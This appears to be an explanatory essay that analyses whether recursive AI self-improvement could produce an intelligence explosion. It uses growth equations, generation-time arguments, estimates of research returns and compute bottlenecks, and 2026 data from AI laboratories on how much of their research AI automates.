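These are limits on computation, and ability may grow much more slowly than computation does. If each extra variable in a problem doubles the work, a computer that can handle 100 variables could handle only 216 after becoming $10^{35}$ times faster. Yampolskiy notes that if computer scientists are right that some classes of problem are inherently hard, we will only ever solve large cases approximately. He adds that better solutions would then come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. This goes too far, because finding a good approximation takes cleverness, as Deep Rybka 3's advantage over Deep Blue illustrates.

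### A problem that intelligence hardly helps with

In some problems the obstacle is a lack of information. Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring today's conditions grow into large errors in the forecast. Suppose the errors double every two days. An initial error $\varepsilon$ then grows to $\varepsilon \times 2^{t/2}$ after $t$ days, and the forecast becomes useless once this passes some threshold. If we measure everything ten times more accurately, the forecast stays useful for longer by

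$$t = 2 \log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ days.}$$

Measurements a million times more accurate would add about 40 days to the forecast. Adding a year would take measurements about $10^{55}$ times more accurate. A superintelligence might invent much better instruments and use their data perfectly, but each tenfold improvement would still add only 6.6 days. This calculation is also generous. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones, which might limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks however good the measurements are.

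A much more intelligent machine could still build better flood defences, or predict the average rainfall for the season, which doesn't require knowing what happens on each day. But it couldn't work out a detailed forecast for the same day next year. Many plans depend on predictions of this kind, and planning further ahead would add little to them.

### Six kinds of ceiling

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six levels at which a self-improving system might stop. It doesn't specify how far above human level each one is, but the physics and the examples from games provide a partial answer.

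| Ceiling | Why it might stop improvement | Is it far above human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead | In some tasks; in others people are already at or near it |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow | Yes for computation; unknown for overall ability |
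| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits | Yes for speed; unknown for overall ability |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be much worse than some other design | Yes in games such as Go; unknown in general |
| Training data | Much of what people know has never been written down | Unknown, and perhaps below human level for some skills |
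| The starting system | Its own weaknesses may stop the process early | Unknown |

The evidence that there is room far above the human level is strongest for computation, where the physical limits exceed the brain's estimated capacity by so much that errors in the estimates hardly matter. This supports Chalmers's view that the laws of physics don't happen to cap intelligence just above the human level. But other limits may be lower, and self-improvement will stop at the lowest one.

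For some skills, a lack of data may be the first limit a system reaches. A system can generate any number of Go games to learn from, but it would have to collect data from the world to learn what a nurse knows about how patients look shortly before they get worse. Yampolskiy suggests another possible limit. A mind might get harder to understand as it becomes more complex, so a system that could fully analyse itself at first might lose this ability as it improved. This would be less of a problem for Good's chain of machines, in which each machine designs the next and doesn't need to understand its own workings.

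The last four ceilings can also move. A system that had reached the limits of silicon might help invent a different kind of hardware, and one that had run out of data might run experiments. Yampolskiy expects that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems will eventually reach it by different routes and converge on much the same design, a practical variant of AIXI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is more doubtful that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. A system stuck at a lower ceiling may be bad at the particular kind of research needed to raise it.

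## What growth equations say about improvement without end

Even if every ceiling is far away, a self-improving system might get near one within a few years or take millions of years. That depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Economists and AI researchers often describe this with a single equation. If $A$ is a measure of an AI system's ability, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

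The constant $k$ sets the pace of growth, and the exponent $r$ sets how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. $A$ then passes every finite level by a fixed date, where its graph has a vertical asymptote, and growth is called singular. Benthall's two equations behave like $r=1$ and $r=0$ once the system is intelligent enough.

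$A$ has no ceiling in any of these cases. Even when $r$ is −1, $A$ grows roughly as the square root of time and eventually passes any level. So we can't use this equation to find out whether improvement could go on forever, because using it already assumes that it could. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the lack of a ceiling comes from using a simple power of $A$. If we subtract a second term that starts small and later catches up with the first, $A$ levels off. The equation is more useful for working out how long improvement would take.

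Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field takes the asymptote literally and expects $A$ to become infinite. Advocates of these models claim only that the curve might fit well over a large range before something stops the growth. He cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the last million years. A curve like that has an asymptote, but the population never reached it, because its growth rate peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen.

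### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^\lambda A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ reflects how productive each one is. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent $\beta$ reflects how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of $A$ multiplies the percentage growth rate by $2^{-\beta}$, so growth slows. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially only because the population had also grown exponentially.

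This changes if AI does the research. Let $A$ now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it provides per unit of computing power. If a laboratory devotes an amount $C$ of computing power to research, then $L = CA$, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^\lambda A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^\lambda A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

With $C$ fixed, $\delta C^\lambda$ is a constant, so this is the original equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Each doubling of efficiency gives the laboratory twice as many researchers, which multiplies its output by $2^\lambda$, but the doubling also makes the next improvement harder to find. Growth therefore speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller.

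Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the first doubling takes a year. Then $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take 7.7 years in total. If we swap the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

| Increase in $A$ | $\lambda=0.6$, $\beta=0.4$ | $\lambda=\beta$ | $\lambda=0.4$, $\beta=0.6$ |
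|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| About 1,000 times | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About 1 million times | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| About $10^{30}$ times | 7.7 years | 100 years | 7 million years |

An error of 0.2 in each exponent can therefore turn an explosion into a process that would outlast our species. (The next section covers attempts to estimate these returns from data.)

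This derivation is about efficiency, not intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because $A$ could become infinite while the laboratory only ran more and more copies of the same researcher. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the bound applies only to how much research the AI does, so how much more intelligent it would get remains open.

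The value of $\lambda$ might also be different for machines. In an afterthought to his 1985 paper on the timing of AI, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote that it is better to have two experts in the same head than in the same room. Scientists talk to one another slowly, while the parts of one large machine could share everything they know. He therefore expected a machine with $n$ times the processing capacity to do much more than $n$ times as much science, which would put $\lambda$ above 1. Jones's limit of 1 comes from experience with human researchers, so it may not apply to machines.

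### Faster than exponential, but with no asymptote

When growth depends on a power of $A$, it either has an asymptote or is no faster than exponential. Ord shows that this isn't true of growth in general. Suppose that $dA/dt = f(A)$, where $f$ is any positive function. The time $A$ takes to make a small gain is the size of the gain divided by $f(A)$. To find how long it takes to become infinite, we add up these times:

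$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

There is an asymptote if and only if this integral is finite.

Now let $f(A) = A \log A$. The percentage growth rate is proportional to $\log A$, which rises without limit, so $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of $1/(A\log A)$ is $\log(\log A)$, which also rises without limit, so even with this explosive growth $A$ does not become infinite in any finite time. The solution is $A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$. If $A$ starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

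Ord suggests how such an equation might arise. Let $A$ be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one gets slightly more productive as the others make discoveries, so that its output is proportional to $\log A$. The total output is then proportional to $A\log A$. Ord later discovered that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had already proposed the same equation for the same reason. Kurzweil is famous for predicting a technological singularity, but he preferred this equation because it has no mathematical singularity. He found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

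Ord concedes that this is a narrow case. Even a little duplicated effort, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, could bring the growth rate back down. The case matters more once we drop the assumption that every improvement takes effect immediately.

### Generation time

The equations so far are continuous, so an AI that is 0.001% better immediately starts improving itself 0.001% better. Real improvement comes in steps. Someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. If $A_n$ is the system's ability after $n$ turns of the loop, then

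$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n).$$

With $f(A) = A^2$ and a starting value of 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. In discrete steps, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Each step adds a finite amount, so $A$ is still finite after any finite number of steps. If each step takes a year, no choice of $f$ can make $A$ infinite in a finite time.

The only way to get one is to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Let $T_n$ be the time that the $n$th turn takes, which is the generation time, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the gain from it. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if

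$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite and } \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

The proof has three cases. If the times the turns take add up to infinity, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so their total gain is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, $A$ has a ceiling however many turns there are. If infinitely many turns happen before some date and their gains add up to infinity, $A$ must pass every level by that date.

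Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough. If they are 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is about 1.64 years. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly, even though the generation times approach zero. The gains don't need to grow for the total improvement to be unlimited. They can stay at 1 per generation, or even shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on.

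Even enormous gains can't produce a vertical asymptote if generation times shrink too slowly. Ord compares two loops, which we can start at $A=1$. In the first, the $n$th generation takes $1/n$ years and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. In the second, it takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds $1/n$. Only the second loop has an asymptote, but it takes about 101 years to get there. After just over two years, the first loop has reached a number with 620 digits, while the second has reached about 3 and will need another six decades to reach 100. So knowing whether growth has an asymptote may help us very little in predicting which of two systems will be more capable at any time we care about.

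People often track doubling times instead, and these can be misleading. Suppose a system's ability is squared every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its average doubling time falls from twelve months to six weeks and keeps halving. The generation time is still a year, so there is no asymptote, although the falling doubling time might suggest one.

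Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and that improving the main training process takes months. An AI could redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly finds that the delays are shortest for software, where new models have to be trained, and longest for chip production, where companies have to build new factories.

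If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. At first people do the research and $A$ grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each turn gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at a machine's pace, and it levels off when $A$ nears a ceiling. This assumes that every turn multiplies $A$ by the same factor. If each turn adds a fixed amount instead, growth is linear after the generation time reaches its minimum.

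### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described an explosion that comes mainly from shorter intervals between improvements. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years, and he assumed that the rate depended on how many computer scientists were working to reduce it. If machines could do this work, the same money would buy more of them as computing got cheaper, and they would make computing cheaper still.

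Ord reduces this idea to a simple series. Suppose machines already do all the work of improving computers and take two years to double computing speed. Each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. As with Chalmers's machines, speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because it takes that long to build and install the new hardware. The first four doublings are unaffected and end after 3.75 years. The fifth should have taken six weeks but takes three months, so it ends at year 4. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas without the limit their speed would have become infinite by then. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is a 16-fold increase every year. It reaches 512 times the starting level at year 5 and passes a million times that level by year 8.

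The minimum removes the asymptote, but computers would still get 16 times faster every year. If the minimum were one year instead, speed would only double annually. If it were one week, speed would double 52 times a year, increasing by a factor of more than four quadrillion, though the system would presumably reach a physical limit long before the year was over.

Solomonoff's own model is more complicated because the machines cost money. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with $c=1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let $R$ be the rate of spending. Then

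$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac,$$

where $a$ is about 0.173, which makes $x$ double every four years when $c$ stays at 1. Together these give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{a}{2}(c^2 - 1) + R.$$

Once $c$ is large, the $c^2$ term dominates, so the community grows as if $r$ were 2. Solomonoff calculated that $c$ would become infinite after about 4.6 years if $R$ is 1, which means spending enough in a year to match the whole human community at the starting price. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, a delay of only 17 years.

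He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. If spending runs at $10 million a year from 2025, that guess puts his "infinity point" around 2036. But he didn't believe growth would really become infinite. In science, he wrote, infinities usually mean that the equations stop being valid nearby, and his equations depended on costs that kept falling exponentially. Costs had fallen that way only because engineers kept inventing new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He forecast that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years from 2025.

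### Why measurements can't settle the matter

Ord argues that measuring whether $r$ exceeds 1 can't confirm or rule out singular growth unless we already know what form the equation takes. Whether there is an asymptote depends on how the curve behaves all the way to infinity, and we can measure only the part we have reached.

Suppose $r$ is 0.8 until $A$ has risen a thousandfold, as in the right-hand column of the table above, and 1.2 after that, perhaps because the AI has found a better kind of algorithm. For 20 years every measurement would show the growth rate falling, but the asymptote would come about 27 years after the switch. If $r$ instead fell from 1.2 to 0.8, measurements would show the growth rate rising for almost six years, but there would be no asymptote.

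The trouble remains even if the equation never changes. Growth at the rate $A^{1.001}$ reaches infinity in a finite time, while growth at the rate $A\log A$ doesn't. But once $A$ is above 3, $A\log A$ is larger until $A$ has nearly 4,000 digits. No real quantity will cover that range, so nobody could tell from the speed of growth which process would reach infinity in a finite time. Measures of AI ability are also rough, and a small error in estimating $r$ is enough to put the estimate on the wrong side of 1.

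Rising growth rates don't prove that an asymptote is coming either. Suppose an AI system's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would multiply about 310-fold in a year, but there would be no asymptote. Someone who considered only the $kA^r$ model would wrongly conclude from the first three months that $r$ was above 1 and an asymptote was coming.

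Ord still thinks that a measured $r$ above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. He would also check whether $r$ is rising or falling, and how far and how fast the generation time could shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. This seems sensible, because engineers can investigate the minimum generation time directly, whereas nobody can observe how $r$ will behave at levels of ability that no system has reached.

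### How far growth runs before it stops

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply Jones's approach to AI that can do all of AI research. They ask whether better software alone could keep speeding up progress if hardware stayed fixed, and conclude that it probably could. They also conclude that such AI might produce far more advanced systems within months.

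Their report is mainly about whether progress speeds up, not how far it goes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a later version of the model that adds a ceiling and accounts for research needing computing power for experiments as well as labour. If labour makes up a share $\alpha$ of the research input and experiments make up the rest, the exponent in the growth equation becomes $1 + \lambda\alpha - \beta$. The paper's central assumption is that $\alpha$ is 0.5, which lowers the exponent in the earlier example, where $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, from 1.2 to 0.9. Growth then slows down and no longer has an asymptote.

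Davidson and Houlden use $r$ for a different quantity, the ratio $\lambda\alpha/\beta$. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, but their median ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.05.

They assume that this ratio falls by a fixed amount every time software doubles, and that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. They estimate that the ceiling is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), with 11 in the middle. A sixth of 11 orders of magnitude is a gain of about 70-fold, after which progress slows. If the ratio starts at 3.6, the top of their range, progress keeps accelerating for nearly three quarters of the way.

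The model starts with a jump in speed, when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The median assumption is that this makes software progress eight times as fast as it was in 2020–2024. With the median values, the model's equations give about 25 doublings of software in the first year, or roughly three years of AI progress at the recent rate. But the pace never rises more than about 16% above its level just after the jump. Had it stayed at eight times the old rate all year, there would have been 32 doublings. In the median case, the explosion comes almost entirely from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds little before diminishing returns slow progress.

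Davidson and Houlden also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. They tried one variant in which training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, and another in which AI takes over research gradually, starting from less advanced systems. The table shows how often each version produced a given amount of progress within one year.

| Version of the model | At least 3 years of progress | At least 10 years of progress |
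|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% |
| Shorter training runs | 57% | 19% |
| Gradual takeover | 59% | 32% |

The variant with shorter training runs accounts for generation time. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the AI has to use one doubling of software to halve the length of training rather than to make the system more capable. This makes little difference to the results, partly because it slows deceleration as well as acceleration. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, found a larger effect. The explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if that run lasts 30 days. In both studies, training runs keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, but Ord objects that they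 would reach a minimum length.

The model's weakest part is its estimate of the distance to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations, and estimate that a human's first 30 years of learning take about $10^{24}$. The gap is roughly four orders of magnitude, or between two and six once they allow for uncertainty. They add another four to ten because a machine could learn from more and better data than any person, with an algorithm that didn't have to run in a brain. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest recorded gain in training efficiency they found was two orders of magnitude over three years, far below even their lowest total. They note that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

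It is hard to say what such gains would mean for intelligence. Davidson and Houlden cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute, which combines hardware and software efficiency, might let a laboratory run a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden take this to mean that 30,000 AIs at the level of a top expert would become 30 million, each about three times as far above the top expert as that expert is above a typical one. Together they could do vastly more research than people can, but each AI would still be much closer to us in intelligence than we are to a mouse, and so would fall well short of Chalmers's AI++.

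## Whether AI research yields less as it advances

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the explosion fades once research gets harder faster than better software can add researchers. How soon that happens depends on the returns to research, or how much progress a given amount of effort yields. Researchers have tried to estimate these returns from the history of other technologies, AI laboratories' spending and, in 2026, the work AI systems do inside those laboratories.

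### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't supported their assumptions about growth. Their arguments require intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. Very few things have done this, so he thinks the burden of proof is on Chalmers and Bostrom. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down.

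One reason AI research might yield less as it advances is that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by tracking research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity in semiconductors therefore fell by almost 7% a year.

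These figures can support the case for recursive self-improvement, even though they show research productivity falling. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling raised the research needed for the next one by only about 14%. If machines running on those chips had done the research, each doubling would have roughly doubled the number of researchers, far more than the extra 14% required, and progress would have sped up. Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion only if ideas get harder to find faster than self-improvement adds researchers.

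Semiconductors may be an unusually favourable case. In the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, yet productivity grew no faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also point out that Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as staff. The chip industry's record therefore doesn't tell us what extra researchers would have achieved without extra equipment. (The 22 authors of this paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.)

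Thorstad's second reason, which Chollet also gives, is that growth runs into bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a small example that Anthropic has already met, in which its model Claude produced code so quickly that human review became the constraint.

However, AI may take over the slow tasks too. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three co-authors in which automating software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause an explosion despite bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so this argument shows only that bottlenecks wouldn't necessarily prevent an explosion.

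Thorstad also argues that performance rises more slowly than its inputs. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration improved roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Language models show a similar pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Ten times as much computing power for training adds about 15 points, and a hundred times as much adds about 30.

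Whether these returns are small depends on how much each point adds to a system's research productivity. If each point made a system 15% more productive at research, 15 points would make it about eight times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the feedback loop doesn't depend on how we scale the scores. If a new scale makes capability seem more responsive to better algorithms, it also makes research seem less responsive to capability, and the two effects cancel. So Thorstad is right about the scores, but to find out whether AI research will slow down, we need to know how much extra research a more capable system does.

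### Whether more researchers need more computing power

AI could add many researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. Models have produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's daily capacity would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that an AI at the level of a human expert would need no more computing power than current systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so this would be at least a thousandfold increase.

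But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. When $\sigma$ is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits what the other can achieve. The table applies their equation to a laboratory whose computing power for experiments stays fixed, with equal weight on labour and computing power.

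| Increase in researchers | Research effort if $\sigma=0$ | If $\sigma=0.5$ | If $\sigma=1$ | If $\sigma=2.58$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |
| 1 million times | 1 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 320,000 |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the laboratory's research effort. Software could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as it improved, and then a fixed team of people could eventually cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires only that $\lambda$ exceed $\beta$, as in the simple model without experiments. Davidson and Houlden's labour share of 0.5 represents the case in between, where $\sigma$ equals 1.

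A low $\sigma$ prevents an explosion but doesn't impose a ceiling. Software would keep improving, but more and more slowly, as it would in a laboratory whose staff never grows.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power got much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, this suggests that computing power and staff can replace each other. The first version of their analysis gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means companies use about six times as much computing power per employee when staff become twice as expensive relative to computing power.

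The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the most advanced models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. This version gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

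The same data therefore support both a possible software explosion and almost no benefit from automating research. The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and staff numbers that don't separate researchers from people in operations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but Epoch's ratio of research to training is 27 times as high.

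Neither estimate is strong evidence. The assumption weakens the second version most, because if the ratio is constant, so is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and the data can't show how companies behave when that number changes. The first version has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result.

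AI might also get better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones, which would make each near-frontier experiment matter less. Researchers can already make some of these predictions. But small experiments may be misleading, because some improvements help only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage is large with lots of computing power and relatively small without it.

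Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further, even to a million, does nothing until the laboratory gets more computing power. Real algorithms needn't be this restrictive, but in such a case software alone would reach a ceiling even if the algorithms could improve forever.

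Laboratories could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress, computing power is a bottleneck.

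### What laboratories reported in 2026

Most of the estimates so far come from a time when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research their systems did. Several of the figures below appear in Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the data, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced OpenAI's chart of spending on coding agents.

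| Measure and who reported it | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads (Anthropic) | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | How valuable the work is |
| Share of approved code that AI wrote (Anthropic) | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Deciding what to build and checking it |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day (Anthropic) | About 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Whether the extra code is useful |
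| Productivity gain that its staff reported (Anthropic) | About 4 times, in April 2026 | Any independent check |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported (METR) | 1.4 to 2 times, in early 2026 | Any independent check |
| Median researcher's daily spending on coding agents (OpenAI) | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | What the spending achieved |

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, in the first row, counts work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index can also rise without AI replacing any human work. If people keep doing the same 100 tasks and AI adds 35 less important ones, AI's share is 26%.

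In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. That leaves open a smaller acceleration, and it is the company's own judgement of its progress. But it fits the index better than one might expect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, gives a formula for the most that AI can add while people still have to do some of the tasks. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let $\sigma$ now measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), when $\sigma$ is below 1, research capacity can never exceed

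$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

times what the people could do alone, even with unlimited computing power for the AI.

If $\alpha$ is 0.26, the limit is 1.35 when $\sigma$ is 0 and 1.83 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. The index isn't quite the same as $\alpha$, since AI also helps people with the work it doesn't lead, but these limits suggest that AI can do a lot of research without doubling the pace. The formula is also a reason not to extrapolate from slow progress so far. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times if it can do 99%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so a modest effect now is compatible with a very large one later.

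Surveys are weak evidence about the size of the effect. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report and criticised its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It objected to Anthropic's wider argument too, because AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

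OpenAI's chart of spending on agents shows that its researchers came to rely on them, but it doesn't measure what their research produced. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, spending on agents rose steeply without a matching improvement on those tasks. That would be some evidence of diminishing returns, although researchers may have used the agents mainly for other work. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

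Other results look better for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well people and Claude make decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the people half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. This shows progress in judgement on individual decisions, whereas Kirgis's agents had to keep making good decisions for six days.

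According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, nearly all information about automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies can therefore choose which figures to publish, and may measure the same thing differently.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine these figures into a test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory stopped adding people and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs if the product of three numbers is above 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve.

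They take the first number to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Nobody has measured the second number directly, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's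 survey figures of 1.4 to 2 times would give only 2% to 4% per point.

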